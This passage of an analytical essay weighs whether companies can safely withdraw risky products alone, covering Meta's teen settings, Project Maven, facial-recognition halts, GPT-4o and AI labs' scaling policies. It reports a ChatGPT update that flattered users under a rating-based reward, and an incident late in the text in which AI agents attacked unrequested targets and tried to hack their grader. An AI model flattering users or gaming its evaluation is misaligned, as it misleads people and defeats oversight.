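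In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced it would bring political posts back. It called the old policy too blunt and said it would tailor the amount to each person. Zuckerberg said the recent elections felt like a cultural turning point towards free speech. Meta did not say it had been losing users to a rival. In the same announcement, it replaced its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, a method it said had worked on X. A competitor's example can therefore lead a firm to loosen its rules as well as tighten them.

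### Private accounts for teenagers

Companies seldom publish what they expect to lose by making a design safer. Several of Meta's forecasts became public through *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a court filing by six American school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. The filing contains one side's selection of internal documents and testimony, and its claims are allegations. In the *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the judge refused the companies' request to decide one district's case in their favour without a trial, but this does not establish that the allegations are true.

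The longest dispute concerns whether teenagers' Instagram accounts should be private by default, so that strangers cannot see their posts. The plaintiffs allege the following sequence:

- Autumn 2019: almost everyone whom Meta's researchers interviewed in Los Angeles thought that younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended this for all teenagers, with limits on tags, mentions and group messages from strangers.
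- Spring 2020: Meta's growth team forecast that private accounts by default would lose the company 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. Another internal estimate was that the default would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In April, Meta decided against it.
- August 2020: the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended a launch. The growth team alone advised against it, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. Meta did not launch it that year.
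- 2021: Meta launched a weaker version. New users under 16 saw a choice between a public and a private account, with private already selected. Existing users kept their settings.
- Late 2024: Meta applied private settings to all teenagers, including those who already had accounts.

A 2.2% loss is small by the standards of this subject. Suppose teenagers would have spent 1,000 hours on Instagram, and 22 of those hours move to a rival that is twice as harmful. Total harm still falls if private accounts make the remaining 978 hours more than 2.3% less harmful. If the rival is only as harmful as Instagram, any improvement in those hours is enough. The forecasts gave Meta a commercial reason to wait, but they only weakly support the claim that acting alone would have done no good.

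TikTok, Meta's main rival for teenagers' time, had also acted before Meta did. It stopped users under 16 from sending direct messages in April 2020, the month Meta allegedly decided to keep its defaults, and made their accounts private by default in January 2021. YouTube made teenagers' uploads private by default that August. TikTok kept growing after both of its changes. A British code on the design of services for children was due to take effect in September 2021, so the companies may have been responding to regulators as much as to each other.

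The plaintiffs blame Meta's delay for 1.9 billion unwanted interactions, a figure they get by multiplying 5.4 million by the days in a year. This assumes the default would have covered every teenager and worked fully from the first day. There is more direct evidence that the 2021 version fell short. In a company survey that July, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram within the past week. The plaintiffs also cite an internal finding from February 2022 that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults.

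Meta rejects this account, arguing in *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose quotations selectively to build a misleading story. It says it introduced private accounts for teenagers even though this "could hurt engagement and growth", and reports that teenagers in the new settings had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram overnight. It has also said that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 kept the restrictions, though users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. In court, Mosseri denied that Instagram had delayed safety measures to protect engagement, according to exchange4media's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri defends Meta’s teen safety record in addiction trial*.

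Another Meta witness, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, went further and testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, as Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports. If that is true in the long run, Meta could have made these changes alone without losing profit, and the growth team's forecasts included only part of the effect.

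### Changes that companies fear they cannot take back

In the same filing, the plaintiffs say Meta reversed a protective measure partly because of its competitors. In October 2019, it temporarily banned Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended keeping the ban, citing harm to body image and mental health. Meta lifted it in May 2020 but did not promote the filters in its own gallery. An internal document lists competitiveness and growth among the main considerations, on the grounds that any restriction would probably reduce engagement "if people go elsewhere". This is the replacement argument, made internally rather than as a public defence. The plaintiffs quote no estimate of how many people would have left or whether a rival's filters would have harmed them as much.

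Meta also tested hiding like counts on posts. Its researchers found that this made users less likely to feel worse about themselves, but it also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. According to the plaintiffs, Meta shelved the change in 2020 because of these losses, then released it in 2021 as an option that few people chose. Zuckerberg had boasted of giving up 5% of time spent in 2017, about 17 times as much as hiding likes reduced it.

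The difficulty of reversing a change can discourage a company from trying a safer design. In 2021, Meta was preparing "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes of use, and a team wanted to test it as the default for new teenage users. The plaintiffs allege that managers refused because of a "one-way door" principle, meaning that Meta could hardly switch off a feature of this kind after launch without looking bad. Meta instead made it optional. Exchange4media reports trial evidence that only about 1.8% of teenagers had chosen it by 2024, when Meta made it the default for them. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that Mosseri told the court uptake had been lower than he hoped and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner.

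### Three kinds of reversibility

Infinite scroll, which keeps loading posts so that a feed never ends, shows why "reversible" needs three separate meanings. Aza Raskin released it in 2006. In Tennessee's trial against Meta, he testified that he had needed "less than 10 lines of code" to add a delay that disrupted users' continuous scrolling, according to Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*. The design is therefore very easy to reverse as software.

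Ten lines of code can remove valuable advertising space. Meta reportedly lost 1% of advertising revenue by hiding likes, which would have been nearly $860 million a year if it applied to the whole company, based on its 2020 revenue. No comparable estimate is public for a scrolling delay. The cost would depend partly on the company's goal. Instagram's top data scientist told the Tennessee jury that its goal is more sessions by teenagers rather than more time, though their time has risen too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. A delay that shortened visits without reducing their number would not conflict with that goal, but it would leave less time to show adverts.

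Reversing a design change may not undo its effects on people. Swift (2026), in *'Infinite scroll' inventor tells N.M. Meta jury he fell prey*, reports that Raskin could not stop using infinite scroll, even though he had invented it and understood the psychology behind it. A delay might help people with such habits, but it would not give back the time they had already spent. In the experiment on X's feed, people's opinions and the accounts they followed did not automatically revert either.

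The table grades how easily a company could undo each change, or did undo it. The grades are judgements based on the histories above.

| Change | Software | Business | Users and creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time (2012) | Easy | Hard: hours became the main goal | Hard: creators had moved to longer videos |
| Facebook shows fewer viral videos (2017) | Easy | Easy: more video meant more use | Fairly easy: viewers returned to passive video |
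| Facebook rewards comments and reshares (2018) | Easy: staff changed the weights several times | Moderate: Zuckerberg resisted losing interactions | Hard: publishers had lost traffic and parties had changed their tone |
| YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos (2019) | Easy | Easy: under 1% of videos | Moderate: videos remained, but their makers lost new viewers |
| Instagram and YouTube add short video (2020) | Moderate: the old ranking has fewer friends' posts to show | Hard: Reels earns over $50 billion a year | Hard: viewers and creators have built habits and careers around it |
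| Meta reduces political posts (2021) | Easy: reversed in 2025 | Easy: a small share of what people saw | Moderate: publishers had to rebuild their audiences |
| Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private (2021 and 2024) | Easy | Hard: a return to public accounts would look bad | Mixed: teenagers can reopen accounts, but nobody can undo past harassment |
| Instagram tests a full-screen feed (2022) | Easy: withdrawn within weeks | Easy: only a test | Easy: few people had adapted to it |

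Reversing a design change was seldom technically difficult, but it became harder the longer the change had been in place. Facebook changed its weights several times in three years. Instagram dropped its full-screen feed within weeks, when almost nobody had built anything around it, whereas Reels had five years in which advertisers and creators adopted it and users formed habits. This is a small-scale version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change. Platforms can partly avoid the dilemma by running a trial before launch, which may reveal some of the harm while the change is still easy to undo. Meta had such evidence about like counts in 2020.

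## Companies that withdrew a product on their own

Withdrawals test the replacement argument more directly than changes to feeds do, because users cannot keep using the product. The important facts in each case are what the company stopped supplying, who supplied it afterwards and how soon, whether the new supplier was more or less careful, and whether rivals or lawmakers changed course. Few companies withdraw a product out of restraint alone, and most of those described here also faced protests, lawsuits or poor sales. It is therefore hard to know what would have followed a purely voluntary stop.

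### One contract and several bidders

In September 2017, Google signed a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. By the following spring, about 4,000 employees had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). On 1 June 2018, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Executives had played the contract down as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

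Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, had taken up the project by December 2019, according to AI News (2019). That was 18 months after Google's announcement and nine months after its contract was due to end, so the Pentagon had plenty of time to find another supplier. Palantir has kept the work, and in 2024 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven system. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

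Of all these cases, Maven most resembles Williams's story of George and the weapons laboratory. There was one contract to fill, and The Intercept (2019) noted that other technology giants had wanted it. Christensen asks arms exporters for this kind of evidence, and here it supports a replacement rate close to 1. In Williams's story, George's replacement is also more zealous than George. Palantir had built its business on military and intelligence work, so its staff were less likely to object than Google's. Outsiders can't easily judge whether Palantir has been less careful, because much of the work is secret.

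Google's large rivals did not give up military AI in response, but the protest changed Google's own policy for some years. In June 2018 the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By May 2026 it had a new Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that its employees now appeared to have limited leverage.

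### Three halts in one week

Two years after Google's decision, one company that sold facial recognition withdrew its product, and two others followed within three days, according to EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020). Facial recognition identifies people by comparing images of their faces.

| Company | Date in June 2020 | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
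| IBM | Monday 8th | All sales of general-purpose facial recognition | The foreseeable future |
| Amazon | Wednesday 10th | Police use of its Rekognition software | One year |
| Microsoft | Thursday 11th | Sales to US police departments | Until Congress passed a law to govern the technology |

This is the clearest example here against the replacement argument's fifth premise, that rivals will not follow. But the three companies acted during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and each might have stopped without the others. Still, the speed with which Amazon and Microsoft followed IBM suggests some influence. Once IBM had written to Congress, reporters and employees could ask the other two whether they would do the same.

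The companies gave up different amounts of business. Facial recognition was only a small part of IBM's business, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar said in Nation Thailand's *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate*. Microsoft had already refused at least one sale to law enforcement, according to Consumer Reports, and about 250 of its employees had reportedly asked it to end its police contracts. Amazon probably had the most to lose, because state and local police were using Rekognition. It chose the shortest halt and made exceptions for groups that rescue trafficking victims and look for missing children, MeriTalk reported.

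Police could still buy facial recognition from other companies. Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of photographs collected from the web, had recently decided to sell only to government bodies. It was arguably a less careful supplier, because the people in those photographs had not agreed to their use. But Clearview was already selling to police before the halts, so we cannot tell from its later sales how much business it gained because of them. Estimating a replacement rate would require knowing how many police departments switched from Rekognition to another product and how many stopped using facial recognition.

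Microsoft said it would wait for a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, 2020). The think tank New America cited the halts in pressing for such a law (*Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2020). Congress had not passed one by May 2021, when Amazon extended its one-year halt indefinitely. IBM's halt was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 the company accepted a British government contract for a biometric system that included face matching, while maintaining that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition.

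### A billion deleted faceprints

Facebook used facial recognition to suggest whom to tag in a photograph. In November 2021, its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete its numerical templates of more than a billion people's faces. Those people made up over a third of Facebook's users, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, Jerome Pesenti, cited the lack of clear rules and public concern about the technology. The Record's *Facebook to drop Face Recognition* noted that the company had also faced a class action under an Illinois biometric privacy law.

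Rivals had almost nothing to gain from the feature's removal. People used it to label photographs of their friends on Facebook, and few would have left because they now had to type the names themselves. Other companies could supply facial recognition, but not inside Facebook. A firm that removes one feature from a product people otherwise like may therefore lose very few users, even when the feature is easy to copy.

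Meta kept DeepFace, the software behind the system, and users' photographs stayed on the site, so it could compute new faceprints whenever it chose. In October 2024 it began testing facial recognition for two other purposes, to catch scam adverts that use celebrities' faces and to help people recover locked accounts. By 2025 the press was reporting plans to recognise faces through Meta's smart glasses. Because Meta itself chose to bring the technology back, its withdrawal provides little evidence about whether rivals would have offered it in Meta's absence.

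### Vine and the rise of TikTok

In October 2016, Twitter announced that it would close Vine, an app for looping videos of up to six seconds, and it did so in January 2017. Twitter was cutting costs at the time, and Vine's most popular performers had been moving to services where they could earn more. The closure is often treated as a lesson in what happens when a company leaves a market, but it is evidence only about supply and demand, because Twitter did not close Vine for the public's sake.

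When Vine closed in January 2017, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube already carried short videos, and many of Vine's performers had accounts there. TikTok, its eventual successor, launched outside China that September. TikTok was probably more harmful than Vine because it used software to pick clips for people, while Vine mostly showed them what the accounts they followed had posted or shared.

Vine's closure did not necessarily produce TikTok. Musical.ly, which later merged with TikTok, launched in 2014, when Vine was still growing. A better-funded Vine might have lost to TikTok anyway or copied it, as Instagram did. But the case shows that a replacement rate measured soon after a closure can be too low. A measurement in the spring of 2017 would have missed the hours that former Vine users later spent on TikTok, which had not yet launched in their countries.

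### Four days of flattery

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers train such models with reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

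Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company made the mistake of going with the users' reaction, much as a social network relies on clicks. By Sunday 27 April it had changed its mind. It altered the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

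OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update even though its own tests suggested that people preferred it. Users went back to the earlier version, so no rival took the update's place. The withdrawal caused little disruption because the update was only days old and hardly anyone had come to depend on it. In its account, OpenAI did not mention the risk that a competitor would offer users a more flattering product. It promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users looked good.

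### Users who wanted their model back

OpenAI found it much harder to remove GPT-4o itself. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took GPT-4o away from most users, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers complained, Techzine reported in *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

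OpenAI's own users resisted the withdrawal of GPT-4o, for both practical and emotional reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on the model for work or other tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some users had named their chatbot and thought it could not exist on any other model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

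Lai applies the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that dissatisfied customers can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Users who thought their companion existed only inside GPT-4o couldn't move it to another chatbot, so they complained. Lai found few accounts of people switching to another company's chatbot. Wu likewise found, in a larger set of posts collected up to March 2026, that only 2.3% of the 57,419 intelligible posts were mainly about alternatives. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said nothing else was equivalent.

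These counts can't be read as replacement rates, because people who post under #keep4o want the model back, and those who quietly switched to Google's Gemini had no reason to join in. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The counts still help to separate two obstacles that executives can easily confuse. If users move to rivals, the stop reduces harm less, or not at all. If users object and the company gives in, the stop never takes effect, even when no rival offers a substitute. The two obstacles are connected, because a company takes a paying customer's complaint more seriously when that customer could cancel. But a company can reduce users' resistance by giving notice and improving the alternative, and those steps would do little to stop a competitor from bidding for a military contract.

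On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had made newer models warmer and more customisable in response to the earlier complaints, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people liked the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers and had made another model the default. With hundreds of millions of users on ChatGPT, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. Wu's data contain more posts from around this removal than from around the first, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business and education customers kept the model in their customised chatbots until 3 April (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

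Small companies tried to replace GPT-4o. One service, just4o.chat, had launched in November 2025 for what it called "refugees" from GPT-4o and let them import their chatbot's memories, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI retires GPT 4o amid clone and dependency concerns*. The programmer Simon Willison had predicted such services in August 2025, because OpenAI still sold access to GPT-4o to outside developers, who could build their own chat services on it. OpenAI itself could therefore supply part of the replacement. On 17 February it cut developers off from the version closest to the one ChatGPT users had known, but it kept selling an older version from November 2024.

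For most users, the replacement was OpenAI's next model. The company presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance, Wu reports, while many protesters called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of three generations of OpenAI's models, disputes that complaint in its title. If OpenAI is right about emotional reliance, it reduced a harm and kept nearly all the use. The company said it retired the product to concentrate on the models most people use, and did not describe the decision as a sacrifice.

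### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company was facing several lawsuits, including one from the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had killed himself after forming relationships with its chatbots. State attorneys general later cited 2.1 million American accounts whose holders had said they were under 18, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

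Those teenagers had other chatbots to turn to. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that in polling by the non-profit Common Sense Media, nearly three out of four teenagers had used an AI chatbot and about half used one regularly. The polling does not show how many moved from Character.AI to a rival, or whether they went there for companionship or homework help. Robbie Torney, a senior director at Common Sense Media, thought Character.AI should have weaned its young users off more gradually and done more to connect those in distress with real help. The formula for the harm a stop removes does not count the harm to dependent users in the first weeks, which occurs even if no rival gains anything.

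Character.AI's chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, hoped that the move "raises the bar for everybody else", according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its own AI characters until it built a new version. Meta may have been imitating Character.AI, but it was also facing lawsuits over children's safety. Both companies also faced possible legislation, since two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI's announcement.

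The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect, but its accounts point mainly to other causes. In 2024, well before the ban, it was spending $13.8 million a month on computing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the $5.3 million in revenue it earned in its best month, August 2026. By then the ban had been in effect for nine months, and the company was still losing $8–9 million a month. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

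The ban may still have worsened the company's finances. Revenue rose partly because the company had started showing adverts in mid-2025 and spent more on marketing, and this growth could hide lost revenue from teenagers. In a declaration to the court, the chief executive reported 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of two hours a day on the service, but did not say whether those figures date from before or after the ban, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. The lawsuits and regulators that pushed the company towards the ban also added to its costs, so the ban and the bankruptcy partly share a cause.

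The withdrawal has so far remained in effect during the company's sale. Character.AI announced in December 2026 that a bidder had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

### Stops that nobody notices

Rivals clearly took over in only two of these cases, Maven and Vine, and Vine's closure was not an act of restraint. Users forced OpenAI to reverse one withdrawal, but the company later carried it out. The flattering update stayed withdrawn, and the police halts spread from one company to two more. However, a handful of famous cases is not a fair sample.

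A company's withdrawal of a product is easier to notice when a rival replaces it. When Palantir took up Project Maven, reporters could write about the new contractor. When a company drops a product and nobody replaces it, there is no later event to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies withdraw 100 products on their own and rivals replace 30 of them. If the public hears about 80% of the replaced products and 20% of the rest, it hears about 24 that were replaced and 14 that were not. Rivals would then seem to replace 63% of withdrawn products, when the true figure is 30%.

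Secrecy adds to the problem by hiding some decisions to stop a product. OpenAI did not announce the flattering update in advance, so if it had caught the fault during testing, outsiders might never have known. Companies presumably abandon many risky features during testing. Some of these features stay off the market because no rival thinks of them, but rivals launch others a year later, and outsiders don't learn that another company had already abandoned them.

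Companies also choose what to stop, and this biases the sample the other way. They prefer to give up things that cost them little to lose, such as IBM's very small business or a feature that had already led to an expensive lawsuit. A product that earns little is also less likely to attract a successor, so these withdrawals may hold more often than ones that sacrifice more money would. Project Maven fits this pattern, since Google gave up the largest known sum of any of these companies and a successor took over the work.

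## What AI companies have promised about stopping alone

Most of the companies that withdrew a product did so after protests, lawsuits or complaints. The leading AI developers have tried to decide beforehand when they would hold back a model as too dangerous, and have published policies on this. They have revised these policies as competition has grown, and the revisions give some idea of how much weight the developers put on the replacement argument.

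### From a promise to pause to a plan for the industry

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The first version tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stricter defences against misuse and theft. Anthropic committed, almost regardless of what rivals did, to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build more powerful ones but could not yet meet the matching safety requirements.

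In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in responsible scaling policies, Anthropic stressed that it was acting unilaterally and called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy. In May 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. But by then a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk.

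On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its plans for itself are more modest and consist of ambitious research projects on security, close monitoring of its own development work, and published reports on the remaining risks.

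Anthropic justified the change with a version of the replacement argument. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument uses the premises about equal harm and lost influence, but assumes that the rivals' products would be worse.

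In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had already appeared.
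- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

None of these is enough to justify abandoning the promise. Under the old policy, a company had to pause if it could not build the required safeguards, which was the purpose of the commitment. Anthropic needed the replacement argument to explain why it should continue instead.

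Critics objected, with some justification, that Anthropic had dropped a promise others had relied on. Policymakers had heard the company present the pause as the policy's main feature, and some employees had presumably joined because of it. The timing also counts against Anthropic. It had implemented its existing safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at what it called reasonable cost, and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which the promise might have become hard to keep, which is when a promise to stop matters most.

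In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly. The company said it could have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. That would have looked more faithful but achieved less. Anthropic could change the policy, including the 2023 commitment, by itself. It had always called the policy a living document and had narrowed it before. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those protections had to stop, saying its models did not yet warrant defending against them.

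### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic retained some promises to delay. An appendix to version 3.0 lists three situations in which Anthropic would adjust to its competitors. The clauses are unchanged in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

| Situation | What Anthropic would do | Would it delay its models? |
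|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until its safeguards are as good |
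| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under the clause in the top row, a leading company can use its lead to work on safety but never has to fall behind. If it is nine months ahead, it might delay for most of that time, but its duty to delay ends once the lead has shrunk.

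The clause about careful competitors binds Anthropic only if every competitor meets the standard, so one careless company releases it from the duty. In an invented example where four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, all four would meet it only 41% of the time. The number of rivals also affects whether such a clause can spread good practice. If only two companies were racing and both adopted the clause, either could oblige the other to follow by meeting the standard first. With three companies, one careful company would oblige neither of the others, because each would still have a rival that didn't meet the standard.

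No clause requires Anthropic to delay when a careless rival is level with it or just behind, which is the case the replacement argument is about. In April 2026, the company added a passage saying that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic described the passage as a clarification of what was already true. The passage expresses only willingness, so an outsider could not show that the company had broken it.

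If Anthropic goes ahead when it thinks the risk from the industry's AI as a whole is high, and defends its own models partly on the grounds that they add little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about how its competitors' models and safeguards compare. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Christensen's test for arms exporters who claim to make no difference was whether they had tried to find out. This rule requires Anthropic to find out, although it may redact its findings.

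The duties to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic has changed that definition more than anything else in the clauses. In February 2026, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the definition in place since July, either Anthropic's models must be able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost, or progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling is a demanding standard because models that normally improved ninefold in a year would have to improve about 81-fold. If AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress level, this threshold would not be met, however much the tools contributed.

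On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. The amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The evaluation group METR had already raised the possibility that Anthropic was late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

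Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model, and whether it must delay that model depends on its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that believes this can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, so the leader's duty to delay probably does not apply. The duty to match careful competitors would apply only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the safety of all of them, and much of that evidence is secret.

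### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

Anthropic's clauses add duties when its rivals are careful or far behind, whereas the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

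The condition about overall risk is a strict form of the replacement argument, requiring OpenAI to show that almost all the harm its weaker safeguards allowed would have happened anyway through the rival's system. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weaker than it sounds, because the least careful company sets the minimum. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and one company released a dangerous model with a score of 40, a company at 80 could drop to 41 and still be more protective. A third company with the same rule could then drop to 42. Only the condition on overall risk prevents this, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

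Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 recommends certain safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they benefit society much less if only some developers apply them. It adds that the company's own adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The framework sets no criteria for judging other developers' conduct and no minimum level of safeguards that the company would keep whatever its rivals do.

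All three companies therefore accept that their safety measures may depend on what competitors do. Their case is strongest for security against theft, because one company's expensive defences achieve little if a hostile state can steal a similar model from another developer. Competitors' behaviour is a weaker excuse for neglecting alignment, the work of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. A company that prevents its own system from escaping control has removed one possible disaster, even if a rival's system might still cause another.

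### Calls to slow down together

During 2026, company leaders moved from explaining why they could not stop alone to proposing that everyone slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said a slower pace would be better. Hassabis thought it would take coordination, and Amodei said the obstacle was geopolitical adversaries building the same technology. In July, employees of the leading AI companies gave the idea its slogan, "Pacing the Frontier", in the petition.

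Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase in September. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a similarly misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

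1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The only commitment Anthropic made on its own was to the evaluators. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training.

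Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that period to studying human psychology in bacteria. He wrote that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

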